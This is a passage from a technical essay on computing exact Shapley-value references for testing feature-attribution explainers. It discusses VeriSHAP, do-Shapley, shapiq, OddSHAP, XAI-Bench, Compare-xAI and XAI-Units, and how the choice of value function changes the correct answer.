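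The number of features therefore doesn't reliably predict the running time. The largest tabular problem that VeriSHAP solved exactly had 25 features, or about 34 million coalitions, and took a median of 316 seconds. But for a network that classified handwritten digits, with the image divided into 64 patches, VeriSHAP found exact values in 34 seconds, because removing many of the patches made no difference to the output. On three other datasets with fewer than 60 features, it couldn't find tight bounds.

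For a 60-feature sonar dataset, VeriSHAP took 13 seconds to determine each Shapley value to within 10% of the network's output, but it couldn't reach 1% within the ten-minute limit. With the output divided among 60 features, a 10% margin may be too wide to show whether a typical score is positive or negative. Bounds can still prove a pattern before they are tight enough to give exact values. If one feature's lower bound is above another's upper bound, the first feature must rank higher.

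### Causal graphs

For some value functions, v(S) is the expected outcome if someone intervenes to set the features in S to particular values. A causal graph shows which variables influence which. The resulting attributions are called do-Shapley values, after the "do" that marks an intervention in causal notation.

Suppose family income affects tutoring, tutoring affects a test score, and only the test score directly affects admission. Once the test score is fixed, changing income or tutoring doesn't affect admission. The eight coalitions of the three features therefore have at most four different values: one for the four coalitions that include the test score, one for the two with tutoring but no test score, one for income alone, and one for the empty set.

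*Exactly Computing do-Shapley Values* (Witter, Parafita and colleagues, 2026) gives an algorithm that finds these groups without listing every coalition and evaluates v once for each group. Its running time is proportional to the number of groups, which can range from about d to 2^d. In graphs learned from 156 real datasets, the number was often well below 2^d. The team used only datasets small enough to enumerate so that they could check the answers, so the experiments don't show how the algorithm performs on much larger graphs.

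The calculation also assumes that the graph is correct. Witter and colleagues used a search procedure to learn each graph from data and then treated it as the true graph. This is reasonable for testing an algorithm, but if the graph is wrong, the attributions will be exact for that graph and not necessarily for the system that produced the data.

### Benchmarking estimators

Exact values are mostly used to test estimators, which evaluate v for only some of the coalitions and infer the Shapley values from those evaluations. KernelSHAP, for example, fits a weighted linear model to the sampled values of v. The number of evaluations is the estimator's budget.

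The software package *shapiq* (Muschalik, Baniecki and colleagues, 2024) supplies precomputed reference values for 2,042 test configurations, based on 100 combinations of application, dataset and model. The applications include feature attribution, feature selection and valuing training data. For games with up to 16 players, which may be features or pieces of data, the package stores v(S) for every coalition S, at most 65,536 numbers. Researchers testing a new estimator can look up these numbers instead of running the model again, which saves the most computation when each v(S) involves training a new model. For larger games, shapiq uses tree algorithms and sums of unanimity games.

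Muschalik and colleagues used two measures, mean squared error and Precision@5. Mean squared error is the average squared difference between the estimated and exact values. Precision@5 is the share of the estimator's five top-ranked features that belong to the true top five. Precision@5 ignores the sizes of the scores, but the exact values are still needed to identify the true top five.

No estimator was best in every case. KernelSHAP and related methods did best at explaining individual predictions, while methods that group coalitions by size did best at valuing data. Muschalik and colleagues attribute this to differences between the games. A model trained on more data tends to perform better, so a coalition's size is a good guide to its value in data valuation, whereas a prediction can jump when a single feature becomes known.

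*An Odd Estimator for Shapley Values* (Fumagalli, Butler and colleagues, 2026), a more recent comparison, introduces an estimator called OddSHAP. It shows that Shapley values depend only on half the difference between v(S) and the value of the opposite coalition, which contains all the features that S leaves out. In the cough-and-fever example, these half-differences are −30 for the empty set, 0 for each symptom alone and 30 for both together. If they replace the original values, each symptom adds 30 points in either order, so the Shapley values are unchanged. OddSHAP samples coalitions in opposite pairs and fits a model only to these half-differences.

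Fumagalli and colleagues tested it on eight value functions with 14 to 101 features, using 30 predictions for each and budgets of up to 20,000 evaluations. They computed the references by enumeration for two neural networks and with TreeSHAP for the other six value functions, which came from XGBoost models with 50 background records. The table gives mean squared errors in millionths for five of the eight, at a budget of about 100 evaluations per feature. LeverageSHAP is an improved KernelSHAP, RegressionMSR fits decision trees to the sampled values and then corrects the result, and FFD-RD assumes that interactions involve at most four features. The outputs have different scales, so the errors are comparable only within a row. A dash means that Fumagalli and colleagues reported no result at this budget.

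| Value function | Features | LeverageSHAP | RegressionMSR | FFD-RD | OddSHAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text (neural network) | 14 | 77 | 31 | 1,600 | 46 |
| Image (neural network) | 16 | 35 | 10 | 530 | 13 |
| House prices (trees) | 15 | 340 | 13 | 1.8 | 0.51 |
| Cancer (trees) | 30 | 32 | 300 | 0.64 | 4.2 |
| Health survey (trees) | 79 | 620 | 240 | – | 58 |

OddSHAP ranked first on four of the eight value functions and second on the other four, the best average rank of any estimator in the study. It ranked first only on tree models, and RegressionMSR had smaller errors on both neural networks. FFD-RD's accuracy varied even more, with the smallest error on the cancer data but much larger errors than the other three estimators on the networks. Fumagalli and colleagues explain that interactions among five or more features are negligible in the tree models but not in the networks.

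Benchmarks of this kind can make estimators that suit tree models look better than they would on other models. Researchers can test estimators only where they can compute a reference, which for more than about 20 features has usually meant tree models. Boetius and colleagues used VeriSHAP's exact values to test estimators on larger neural networks than before. LeverageSHAP beat KernelSHAP, as it had on smaller problems, but the accuracy of TreeMSR, which fits trees, varied widely between datasets, which earlier results on tree models hadn't shown.

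Exact references also show how large the errors are in practice. Mohammadi and colleagues gave KernelSHAP a budget of 1,000 samples to explain 80 texts, using classifiers with 5,000 word features. For each text, they divided the largest error on any feature by the largest true attribution. The median ratio ranged from 10% to 43% across collections of texts.

Pattern-based assertions couldn't replace the references in these studies. Suppose one estimator returns 30.1 and 29.9 for the cough and fever, and another returns 30.001 and 29.999. Both pass Compare-xAI's symmetry test, which allows a difference of one unit, but the first has a mean squared error 10,000 times as large. A pass also doesn't show whether an estimator approaches the correct values as its budget grows. Some methods fit a simpler model to v and report that model's Shapley values. If the simpler model can't represent v, these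 methods may converge to the wrong values at any budget.

Checking the total would not help either. OddSHAP constrains its estimates to add up to v(N) − v(∅) at every budget, so they satisfy efficiency even when the individual scores are inaccurate.

### When no reference is within reach

For some models, researchers have no independent reference. Mohammadi and colleagues had none for their random forests trained on text, which had up to 180,676 leaves and paths up to 100 splits long. They checked only efficiency, measuring how far the sum of the attributions was from the difference between the prediction and the average prediction. This is a pattern-based assertion, like the SHAP library's built-in check of the total.

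A forest classifier outputs a probability, so its attributions should add up to a number between −1 and 1. On the deepest forests, the totals from the SHAP library were wrong by about a billion, and those from Linear TreeSHAP, a faster method, by at least 10^186. QuadraSHAP's totals were correct to within 10^−13. Linear TreeSHAP fails because it reconstructs the coefficients of a polynomial, which magnifies tiny rounding errors. The established methods did not break down this way on the one collection with shallower trees, which were at most 20 splits deep.

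However, attributions can have the correct total and still be seriously wrong, as the Saabas scores showed. Other faults can also leave the total correct in Compare-xAI's "A and (B or C)" example, where the attributions have to add up to 1 − 3/8, or 15/24. The table shows the correct attributions and two faulty sets, in 24ths.

| Calculation | A | B | C | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley values | 11 | 2 | 2 | 15 |
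| Only the order A, B, C | 9 | 6 | 0 | 15 |
| Labels of A and B swapped | 2 | 11 | 2 | 15 |

The second row uses one order instead of averaging over all six. Learning A raises the average output from 3/8 to 3/4, learning B raises it to 1, and learning C leaves it there. The total is correct because the increases along any order sum to v(N) − v(∅). A program that used the wrong orders, or far too few of them, would therefore always pass the efficiency check. A program that mixed up two columns of the data could produce the third row. Efficiency is a single equation, so with d features, d − 1 of the scores can take any values and the last can still make the total correct.

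Other checks can fill part of the gap. For the Cox model with 396,065 features, Mohammadi and colleagues compared the fast version of QuadraSHAP with their own full calculation, and no attribution differed by more than 1.75 × 10^−7. The difference was the same when they loosened the tolerance from one millionth to one tenth, which suggests it came from rounding and not from using fewer points. But the two calculations share the same formula and much of the same code, so a mistake in the formula or the shared code could affect both.

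A game with a known answer provides a more independent check. Mohammadi and colleagues constructed one in which the value is r^−k when none of k features are known, and each feature that becomes known multiplies it by r, until it reaches 1. Two patterns are enough to determine the exact reference in this game. Symmetry requires equal scores and efficiency fixes their total, so each feature must receive (1 − r^−k)/k. With r = 10 and 1,000 features, 300 of which had an effect, QuadraSHAP needed 27 points to get within one millionth of the answer, fewer than the 33 it had calculated in advance.

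### An approximate reference for valuing data

When many organisations pool their data to train a model, the Shapley value can measure how much each dataset contributed. The players are now the data owners, and v(S) is the performance of a model trained on the data from the owners in S. With hundreds of owners, there are too many subsets to enumerate, and computing v(S) for each one may require training a model.

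Tamine, Vono and colleagues (2026), in *An Asymptotic Analysis of the Shapley Value for Dataset Valuation*, propose an approximate reference for this case. They keep one owner's dataset fixed and draw the other owners at random from a common population. Adding the fixed dataset to a pool from k other owners moves the pool's average slightly towards that dataset, by a fraction of about nᵢ/(k·n̄), where nᵢ is the size of the dataset and n̄ the average size. To a first approximation, performance changes by this fraction times cᵢ, which measures how strongly performance responds to a shift in that direction. Averaging over all pool sizes, with I owners in total, gives

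Θᵢ = (nᵢ·cᵢ / n̄) × (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/(I − 1)) / I

With 1,000 owners, this term is about 0.0015 for an owner with cᵢ = 0.1 and twice the average amount of data. Tamine and colleagues prove that the expected difference between the term and the true Shapley value shrinks at least as fast as 1/I. They assume that performance depends smoothly on the distribution of the pooled data, and that the other owners are drawn independently from the same population.

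The term itself shrinks almost as fast, in proportion to log(I)/I, so the proof guarantees only that the relative error falls as 1/log(I). At that rate, going from 1,000 owners to a million would only about halve the relative error. If two estimators differ by less than the reference's error, the comparison can't show which is more accurate.

The reference also favours certain estimators. One that calculated only Θᵢ would get a perfect score, whatever the true Shapley value was. Tamine and colleagues identify a class of estimators that stay close to Θᵢ, including an existing method called DU-Shapley. If such a method scores well, that is partly because it shares an approximation with the reference.

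## How the choice of value function changes the correct answer

Every method in the previous section computes the Shapley values of a given value function. An explainer that uses a different value function estimates different numbers. If a benchmark compares the explainer's output with those Shapley values, it counts the difference between the two targets as the explainer's error.

### Three ways to leave a feature out

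Let f be the model, x the input to explain, S the set of known features and S̄ the set of missing ones. The baseline value function takes the missing values from one fixed input, x′:

v(S) = f(x_S, x′_S̄)

The marginal value function takes them from a record X drawn at random from the data. It averages the output over many such records, whatever the known values are:

v(S) = E[ f(x_S, X_S̄) ]

The conditional value function averages only over records that match x on the known features:

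v(S) = E[ f(X) | X_S = x_S ]

Many papers call the marginal version "interventional" and the conditional version "observational".

*Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum, 2019) distinguishes the last two with a small example. The model takes two binary inputs, x1 and x2, and returns x1, ignoring x2. In the data, x2 always equals x1, and 0 and 1 are equally common. The table shows attributions for the model's output at (1, 1), with a baseline of (0, 0) added to the example.

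| Value function | v, nothing known | v, x1 known | v, x2 known | v, both known | Attribution (x1, x2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | (1, 0) |
| Marginal | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | (0.5, 0) |
| Conditional | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 1 | (0.25, 0.25) |

In the conditional row, learning x2 first also reveals x1, so it raises the expected output by 0.5, from 0.5 to 1. Learning x2 second adds nothing. The Shapley value of x2 is the average of 0.5 and 0, which is 0.25, and the same calculation gives 0.25 for x1.

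All three attributions are exact Shapley values. If a benchmark used the conditional row as its reference, an explainer that calculated the marginal values perfectly would have an error of 0.25 on each feature. Its total error would be 0.5, equal to the whole amount being divided among the features.

These three names still leave some choices open. With a baseline of (1, 1) instead of (0, 0), both features would get zero. The marginal version can fill in missing features from one record or from different records. Sundararajan and Najmi (2020) show in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* that this choice changes the Shapley values for a model that outputs x1 × x2 on the same data. When both values come from one record, the average output is 0.5 and each feature's Shapley value is 0.25. When they come from separate records, the average output falls to 0.25 and each Shapley value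 rises to 0.375.

A dependence can also run in only one direction. *RelShap* (2026) considers a linear model in which x1 determines x2, as a postcode determines a region. Knowing x1 reveals x2, but knowing x2 leaves x1 at its usual average. As a result, half of the credit that x2 would receive under the marginal values moves to x1. If the copying model above used x2 instead of x1, this rule would change the marginal answer from (0, 0.5) to (0.25, 0.25). The original model uses only x1, so its answer would remain (0.5, 0).

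The choice matters less when the features are independent. The marginal and conditional versions then agree, because matching on the known features doesn't change the distribution of the missing ones. If the model is also linear, a baseline of average values gives the same attributions, so one reference can serve all three. But most real datasets have dependent features, and Sarpong and Commey call the value function "often the most consequential modelling choice" in Shapley-based attribution.

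### The many-Shapley-values argument

Sundararajan and Najmi argue that the Shapley value is the only rule that satisfies Shapley's axioms only after someone has chosen the value function v. They list published methods that all use the Shapley formula but give different attributions for the same prediction. Each is the unique solution for its own value function, so uniqueness, which researchers often cite to justify SHAP, can't be a reason to prefer one of them.

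Their argument depends on distinguishing two functions. The model f takes feature values as inputs, while v takes a set of known features. Shapley's axioms concern v, but people who read an attribution usually want to know about f. In the copied-feature example, x2 is a dummy feature of the model because changing it never changes the output. It isn't a dummy in the conditional value function, because learning x2 raises the value from 0.5 to 1. Its score of 0.25 therefore satisfies Shapley's dummy axiom even though the model ignores x2.

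Conditional Shapley values can give large credit to a feature the model ignores. In one of Sundararajan and Najmi's examples, the model outputs y² and ignores x. Nearly every record has x = 1 and y equal to 1 or 2, with an average output of about 2.5, but one very rare record has x = 5 and y = 5. The output for that record is 25, and either value alone identifies it. The conditional Shapley values divide the 22.5 difference from the average equally between the two features, so x gets 11.25. Someone auditing the model for fairness might conclude from this score that the model uses a feature it was required to ignore.

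Their related claim, that conditional attributions aren't linear in the model, is less convincing. They compare the attributions for y² and for x, each explained with only its own feature, with those for y² + x, explained with both. The feature y scores 22.5 for y² alone but only 13.25 for the sum. The scores differ because the list of features changes. If both features are included throughout, each gets 11.25 for y² and 2 for x, which add up to its 13.25 for the sum. The example does show that a conditional attribution depends on which features the analyst includes, even if the model never uses the extra ones.

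Estimating conditional values from data can also give every feature the same score, whatever the model does. The most direct estimate averages the model's output over the training records that match the input on the known features. With continuous measurements, often no other record has exactly the same value, so once any feature is known, the only matching record is the input itself. The first feature in each order then gets the entire difference between the model's output for that input and its average output, and the rest get nothing. Each feature comes first equally often, so averaging over all orders gives them equal scores.

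Sundararajan and Najmi found a milder version of this in a linear model of diabetes progression, trained on data from 442 patients. The model used only three of its ten features, but the conditional method gave nonzero scores to the other seven. Adding a tiny amount of noise to the data would have made all ten scores identical. Sundararajan and Najmi also tried matching records approximately, within 0.1 or 0.2 standard deviations, but the two settings gave different attributions, with no clear basis for choosing between them. An explainer that gave every feature the same score would pass any test that checked only for equal scores.

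Sundararajan and Najmi themselves propose using a baseline. They prove that baseline Shapley values are the only attributions that satisfy a list of axioms about the model itself, including symmetry, a zero score for dummy features, and attributions that stay the same when units change, such as from Celsius to Fahrenheit. This makes the uniqueness claim better justified, but someone still has to choose the baseline. For a rejected loan applicant, they suggest one that shares the applicant's unchangeable features, such as age, so that the explanation covers only what the applicant could change. Where no single baseline is compelling, they suggest averaging over many, which gives the marginal value function.

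Even with the same baseline, two explainers can have different correct answers. For a model that outputs (x1 + x2)³, with a baseline of (0, 0) and an input of (5, 1), the attributions sum to 216. The baseline Shapley values are 170 for x1 and 46 for x2, while Integrated Gradients gives 180 and 36. Integrated Gradients satisfies slightly different axioms from Shapley values, so exact Shapley values are the wrong reference for it.

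### Explaining the model or explaining the data

Janzing and colleagues consider the marginal version correct in general. They treat the model's inputs as causes of its output and reason that setting one input by hand doesn't change the others, even if the corresponding quantities are related in the real world. The missing values should therefore come from their marginal distribution. This argument doesn't require knowing how the features affect one another in the real world. It also reverses the usual view of SHAP, whose creators defined it with conditional expectations and used marginal ones as an approximation. Janzing and colleagues consider the marginal expectations correct and think it is a mistake to try to improve on them.

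*True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020) responds to such general claims by arguing that the choice depends on the purpose. It describes marginal values as "true to the model" because they credit only features the model uses, and conditional values as "true to the data" because they spread credit among features that carry the same information. The paper supports each half of the argument with an experiment.

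The first experiment used a logistic regression that predicted whether borrowers on a peer-to-peer lending site would default. The team ranked each applicant's features by their marginal and conditional Shapley values, then replaced up to ten of them, one after another, with their population averages. The predicted log odds of default fell much faster with the marginal ranking. This follows from the set-up, because setting a feature to its average in a linear model lowers the output by exactly the feature's marginal Shapley value. The experiment illustrates what marginal values mean, but it couldn't have favoured the conditional ones.

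The second experiment used real gene-expression measurements from patients with leukaemia and simulated a drug response as the sum of 40 genes, chosen at random from 1,000, plus noise. These 40 genes gave a target that didn't depend on either value function. The team trained a Lasso model, a linear regression that tends to pick a few features from each correlated group and drop the others. Ranking features by average conditional Shapley value found more of the 40 true genes than ranking them by marginal value. A gene that the Lasso dropped may still be one of the causes, so a biologist looking for candidates for further study wouldn't want it to score zero.

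However, changing the model worked about as well as changing the value function. With marginal Shapley values, an Elastic Net, a regression that shares weight among correlated features, recovered about as many true genes as the Lasso did with conditional values. Tuning and fitting the Elastic Net took seconds, while preparing the conditional calculation for the Lasso took six hours on a laptop.

A feature that a model doesn't use can still get a nonzero conditional score, which can be useful or misleading depending on the question. Chen, Janizek and colleagues trained a linear model of five-year mortality using survey data on 25,535 people, without giving it body mass index. When they included body mass index among the features to explain, it got nonzero conditional scores because it correlates with waist circumference and other inputs. They suggest that such scores could reveal a model that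 relies on proxies for a sensitive feature it doesn't use directly. Sundararajan and Najmi's imagined fairness auditor, however, would wrongly conclude from such a score that the model uses the feature, when the score shows only that the feature helps predict the output.

Yeh, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Threading the Needle of On and Off-Manifold Value Functions for Shapley Explanations*, criticize both approaches. Baseline and marginal methods evaluate the model on feature combinations absent from its training data, such as the input (1, 0) in the copied-feature example. Conditional methods avoid these combinations in principle but are difficult to estimate, and sampling can require 10 to 100 times as many model evaluations. They also show that someone can manipulate either kind of explanation by changing the model only where data are rare. Their alternative, the joint baseline value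 function, depends on both the model's output and how likely each input is. *Beyond Shapley Values* (2025) describes another family of value functions that replaces conditional expectations with a different type of projection. Each proposal adds another set of exact Shapley values that a benchmark could use.

Tools and papers still differ in which value function they use. According to *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* (2026), recent releases of TreeSHAP use the marginal value function by default, while the shapr package offers many ways to estimate conditional ones. *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) calls the conditional version standard and leaves the marginal one aside. TreeSHAP and shapr should therefore give different answers on correlated data, even if both work correctly.

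### XAI-Bench

Conditional Shapley values are hard to use as a reference on real data because nobody knows the true conditional distributions. Liu, Khandagale and colleagues (2021) avoid this problem in *Synthetic Benchmarks for Scientific Research in Explainable Machine Learning* by generating the data themselves. Their benchmark, XAI-Bench, is the main one that scores a range of explainers against Shapley values computed from known conditional distributions.

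In the simplest version, the features follow a multivariate Gaussian distribution. Each has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, and every pair has the same correlation, ρ. The software computes a label from the features, trains a model to predict it and runs the explainers on the model. For any set of known features, a standard formula gives the distribution of the missing ones. If one feature has the value a, for example, another has an average of ρa and a variance of 1 − ρ². (The paper prints the general variance formula with a plus sign where there should be a minus. This is probably a typing error, but the same slip in the software would distort the references for nonlinear models.)

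"Exact" here describes the distribution. For a neural network, the software still has to sample from that distribution and average the network's outputs. XAI-Bench also includes mixtures of Gaussians and categorical features, with four types of label function ranging from linear to piecewise constant.

GT-Shapley is the Pearson correlation between an explainer's scores and the reference Shapley values. A perfect match gives 1, and random scores give about 0 on average. Multiplying all the scores by a positive number or adding a constant to them doesn't change the correlation, so GT-Shapley doesn't penalize LIME's slopes for their units. This makes it more lenient than a measure of distance, though it still needs a full set of reference values.

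The table shows results for a neural network at ρ = 0.5, averaged over ten trials. SHAPR is the method that the shapr package implements. L2X selects the features that carry the most information about the output, and breakDown adds features one at a time, starting with the one with the largest effect. Faithfulness is the correlation between a feature's score and the change in output when only that feature is missing. Monotonicity concerns how the output changes as features are added in order of their scores.

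| Explainer | GT-Shapley | Faithfulness | Monotonicity |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHAPR | 0.930 | 0.799 | 0.550 |
| SHAP | 0.810 | 0.651 | 0.537 |
| LIME | 0.711 | 0.524 | 0.517 |
| MAPLE | 0.530 | 0.478 | 0.543 |
| Random | 0.004 | 0.002 | 0.525 |
| L2X | −0.014 | 0.000 | 0.535 |
| breakDown | −0.127 | 0.110 | 0.562 |

SHAPR's first place on GT-Shapley is unsurprising because SHAPR estimates conditional expectations and the reference values are conditional Shapley values. Liu and colleagues note that it was designed to improve on SHAP for dependent features. Some versions also model the features as Gaussian, which is correct for these data. SHAP fills in missing features without regard to the known ones, so it would lose points at ρ = 0.5 even with no estimation error.

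The table compares exact marginal and conditional Shapley values for two inputs to a model that outputs x2 + 2·x3, where the three features are Gaussian with ρ = 0.5. The model's weights of 0, 1 and 2 follow the pattern XAI-Bench uses for its linear labels.

| Input | Marginal Shapley values | Conditional Shapley values | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1, 1) | (0, 1, 2) | (0.58, 1, 1.42) | 1.00 |
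| (2, 0, 1) | (0, 0, 2) | (1.31, −0.69, 1.39) | 0.53 |

An explainer that returned exact marginal values would get a perfect correlation for the first input, despite a real disagreement about x1, which the model doesn't use. It would get only 0.53 for the second, even though its calculation was correct. The score therefore doesn't show whether the gap of 0.12 between SHAPR and SHAP in the benchmark comes from estimation error, the difference in targets, or both.

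XAI-Bench can also compute its measures with marginal expectations. A perfect marginal explainer would then score 1, while a perfect conditional explainer would lose points whenever the features were correlated. Liu and colleagues recommend choosing between the two according to whether the application calls for explaining the model or the data. Their published table uses conditional expectations.

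The same issue affects their finding that explainers become less faithful as correlation increases. On a linear dataset, most methods had a faithfulness above 0.9 when the features were independent, but LIME's faithfulness fell by as much as 90% at ρ = 0.99. At that correlation, each feature can be predicted almost exactly from the others, so leaving one out hardly changes the conditional average. The measure then compares LIME's attribution scores with very small numbers. Belaid and colleagues similarly say that XAI-Bench makes it hard to tell whether an explainer has failed a particular test or is generally sensitive to the data distribution.

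In the results, breakDown has the lowest GT-Shapley score and the highest monotonicity. Liu and colleagues attribute its high monotonicity to its greedy order, which suits a measure that also adds features one by one. The low GT-Shapley score is much stronger evidence about breakDown, because all seven monotonicity scores lie between 0.517 and 0.562, with random scores at 0.525 and standard deviations around 0.02. The definition of monotonicity is also unclear. In the text, it is how often a higher-ranked feature changes the output more than the next one does, but in the printed formula, it is how often the higher-ranked feature changes the output less or by the same amount.

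In a second experiment, Liu and colleagues made the synthetic data more realistic. They measured the correlations among 11 chemical properties in a real wine dataset, generated Gaussian features with the same correlations, and labelled each artificial wine according to the most similar real ones. SHAPR again led on GT-Shapley with 0.945, ahead of SHAP at 0.825 and LIME at 0.745. Another measure involves removing the features an explainer ranks highest and retraining the model. SHAPR came last of the seven on that measure with 0.549, below random scores at 0.698, so a close match to conditional Shapley values evidently didn't help there.

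Liu and colleagues describe a trade-off between realistic data and known correct answers. On a scale from 0 to 1, where 0 means identical, the simulated wine features differed from the real ones by an average of 0.20 and the quality ratings by 0.23, which they consider a good fit. However, they compared the features one at a time, and a Gaussian can reproduce the features' correlations without reproducing other ways in which they depend on each other. The reference values are correct for the simulated wines, but how well an explainer's score carries over to the real wines depends on how much the simulation left out. Measuring that would require the real wines' conditional distributions, which are missing.

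### Patterns also depend on the value function

Removing the numbers from a test doesn't remove this problem. The table applies four assertions to the three exact attributions from the copied-feature example.

| Assertion | Baseline (1, 0) | Marginal (0.5, 0) | Conditional (0.25, 0.25) |
|---|---|---|---|
| x2 gets zero | Pass | Pass | Fail |
| x1 ranks above x2 | Pass | Pass | Fail |
| x1 and x2 get equal scores | Fail | Fail | Pass |
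| Neither score is negative | Pass | Pass | Pass |

Only the last and weakest assertion passes for all three. The first is Compare-xAI's dummy-feature test, which Belaid and colleagues took from Sundararajan and Najmi's criticism of conditional Shapley values. The test makes sense for explaining the model, but it would penalize the method that found more of the true genes in the leukaemia experiment.

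Another Compare-xAI test trains a model on x0 + x1, where the two binary features are independent but their values aren't equally common. To pass, an explainer has to give both features the same importance. Suppose x0 equals 1 in half of the records and x1 equals 1 in nine tenths. For the input (1, 1), setting x0 to 1 raises the model's average output by 0.5, and setting x1 to 1 raises it by 0.1, so the marginal Shapley values are 0.5 and 0.1. The conditional Shapley values are the same because the features are independent. Marginal and conditional Shapley values therefore both fail the test, while Shapley values with a zero baseline are 1 and 1 and pass.

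The attributions are still unequal when averaged over the whole dataset, with a mean absolute value of 0.5 for x0 and 0.18 for x1.

Researchers disagree about whether the unequal scores are a fault. Sundararajan and Najmi present a case of this kind as a failure of symmetry, since the model treats the two features identically. Janzing and colleagues defend the result in the same case. They argue that the attribution explains why the output differs from its average, so the feature that is further from its own average should get more credit. They therefore reject the answer that Compare-xAI's test requires, even though the benchmark took the test from their paper.

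The test may have affected the published scores. It belongs to the preprint's stability category, where exact Shapley values score about 15 points lower than LIME. A LIME-style linear fit passes the test because it gives x0 and x1 the same slope regardless of how common their values are. The category includes other tests, and its average doesn't show which ones lowered the exact method's score. But at least part of the gap could arise because this test marks a correct calculation as wrong.

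A companion test makes the two features statistically dependent but keeps the distribution uniform. This test is less of a problem if "uniform" means that each feature equals 1 half the time. The combinations (1, 0) and (0, 1) are then equally common, so swapping the two binary features changes neither the model nor the data. At (1, 1), the marginal and conditional methods both give 0.5 to each feature, and a baseline of (0, 0) gives 1 to each.

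The published version of Compare-xAI adds a test with three features, A, B and C, in which B and C are perfectly correlated. This time the explainer should give a nonzero score to only one of the pair. The test's score is

1 − min(B, C) / max(B, C)

which is 1 if either feature gets zero and the other a positive score, and 0 if they get the same positive score. Conditional Shapley values share credit equally between exact copies, because each copy reveals the other. They would therefore get the lowest score for a correct answer, as the attribution (0.25, 0.25) would in the copied-feature example.

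Marginal values may also fail the test. Two identical columns produce identical splits in a decision tree, so software with a fixed rule for ties will keep choosing the same column. The model then doesn't use the other copy, and a marginal explainer correctly gives it zero. But if the software picks from a random subset of columns for each tree, some trees may use B and others C, and a correct marginal explanation would then give credit to both. The test also needs to check which columns the trained trees use.

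That step would also catch an explainer that credits the copy the model ignores, which could still score 1 because the scoring rule doesn't specify which copy should get zero. The formula can also give results outside the intended range. If B gets −2 and C gets 1, the result is 3, unless the software takes absolute values first.

The two tests of dependence come into conflict as the dependence becomes stronger. If x0 and x1 in the companion test became exact copies, a tree model could predict their sum from x0 alone. The companion test would still require equal scores for the two features, while the correlation test would require a score of zero for one of them. No explainer could pass both tests on the same model and data, although each requirement is reasonable for some value function.

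A test designer can avoid these conflicts by making the two features interchangeable in every way a value function might use. The model must treat them alike, and they must have equal values in the input and equal values in the baseline. Swapping them must also leave the joint distribution of the data unchanged. The original cough-and-fever test meets these conditions when the baseline is a patient with neither symptom, so all three value functions give the two features equal scores. If the data can't be arranged this way, the designer has to specify the value function in the assertion, for example by requiring x0 to rank above x1 under marginal Shapley values. The assertion would then apply only to explainers that estimate those values, not to LIME.

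## Exact references taken from models with known workings

An exact reference can also come from the model's design. Someone who sets every weight of a network by hand knows what each feature does in it, and can work out the expected attributions without estimating any distributions. For example, if the network outputs 2·x1 − x2, the expected attribution for the input (3, 1) with a baseline of (0, 0) is (6, −1). Most explainers get such a simple case right. Networks in which features interact make more informative tests, but the designer must also decide how to divide the effect of each interaction among the features.

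### Why build the model by hand

A trained network is more realistic, but it may not have learned the rule that generated its data. *AGOP-IxG* (2026), for example, introduces an explainer for tabular data and tests it on a linear benchmark of 5,000 records with 20 features, only five of which affect the label. Each of three classes gets a score equal to a weighted sum of those five features plus noise, and the label is the class with the highest score. The reference attributions come from these true weights, but the network trained on the data classified only 92.1% of test records correctly. Noise in the labels explains some of the errors, but wherever the network learned different weights, an explainer that described it accurately would score lower.

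Even a network with perfect accuracy could have different weights, because adding the same amount to all three scores never changes which is highest. Suppose the true weights of one feature are 1, 2 and 1.5 for the three classes. A network with weights of 0, 1 and 0.5 instead would choose the same class for every record. The feature contributes nothing to this network's score for the first class, but the reference would still attribute part of that score to it.

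One remedy is to check what the network learned. In Sarpong and Commey's protocol for text classifiers, researchers plant a word that gives away the label, verify that the trained network relies on it, and only then test whether explainers rank it near the top. This check shows that the network uses the word but not how much the word contributes, so the protocol supports a ranking assertion but not an exact reference.

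*XAI-Units* instead sets the weights by hand. Each of its tabular tests pairs a small network with a synthetic dataset to isolate one kind of behaviour. The network reproduces the intended rule perfectly, so poor training can't cause a wrong attribution. But explainers may behave differently on ordinary networks, so the package also includes trained versions of the same tests.

### References by ablation

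XAI-Units defines its references by ablation: a feature's attribution is the change in output when the feature is set to a baseline value, usually zero. This works for only some tests, so the package uses three kinds of reference.

| What the test provides | Tests | What the score measures |
|---|---|---|
| An exact value for every feature | Weighted sum, conflicting features, interacting features, pertinent negatives, Boolean AND, Boolean OR | Mean squared error |
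| A mask showing which inputs may receive credit | Uncertainty, two image tests, one text test | How much attribution falls inside or outside the mask |
| No reference | Shattered gradients, general Boolean formulas | Stability under small changes, or how well the scores predict changes in output |

A mask is a pattern-based assertion, since it fixes where the credit should go but not how much each input gets.

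The choice of baseline can undermine a test. "Pertinent negatives" are features whose zero value matters, such as a heart rate of zero, and the test's stated aim is that they should get a nonzero score. But the printed rule ablates features by setting them to zero, which changes nothing when a feature is already zero, so its reference is also zero. The test can meet its aim only if the baseline for these features is nonzero.

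In the main experiment, each dataset had ten features, except the one with conflicting features, which had ten more that could cancel the first ten. The team scored the explainers on 1,000 test points in each of five trials. The table shows average mean squared errors on the hand-built networks. DeepLIFT compares each neuron's activity with its activity at the baseline and passes the difference back to the inputs. Input × gradient multiplies each feature's value by the slope of the output at that point. Shapley sampling averages marginal contributions over randomly chosen orders.

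| Explainer | Weighted sum | Interacting | Conflicting | Boolean AND |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepLIFT | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.175 | 0.000 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.175 | 0.000 |
| Input × gradient | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.175 | 0.094 |
| Shapley sampling | 0.000 | 0.073 | 0.055 | 0.010 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.000 | 0.128 | 0.470 | 0.355 |
| LIME, ordinary linear fit | 0.000 | 0.099 | 0.179 | 0.064 |
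| LIME, lasso fit | 0.005 | 0.090 | 0.092 | 0.058 |

The explainers differ very little on the weighted sum. On the interacting features, the three methods that work backwards through the network have no error, while every method that changes the inputs has some. Someone reading only that column might conclude that Shapley sampling is inaccurate.

### A fault in Captum

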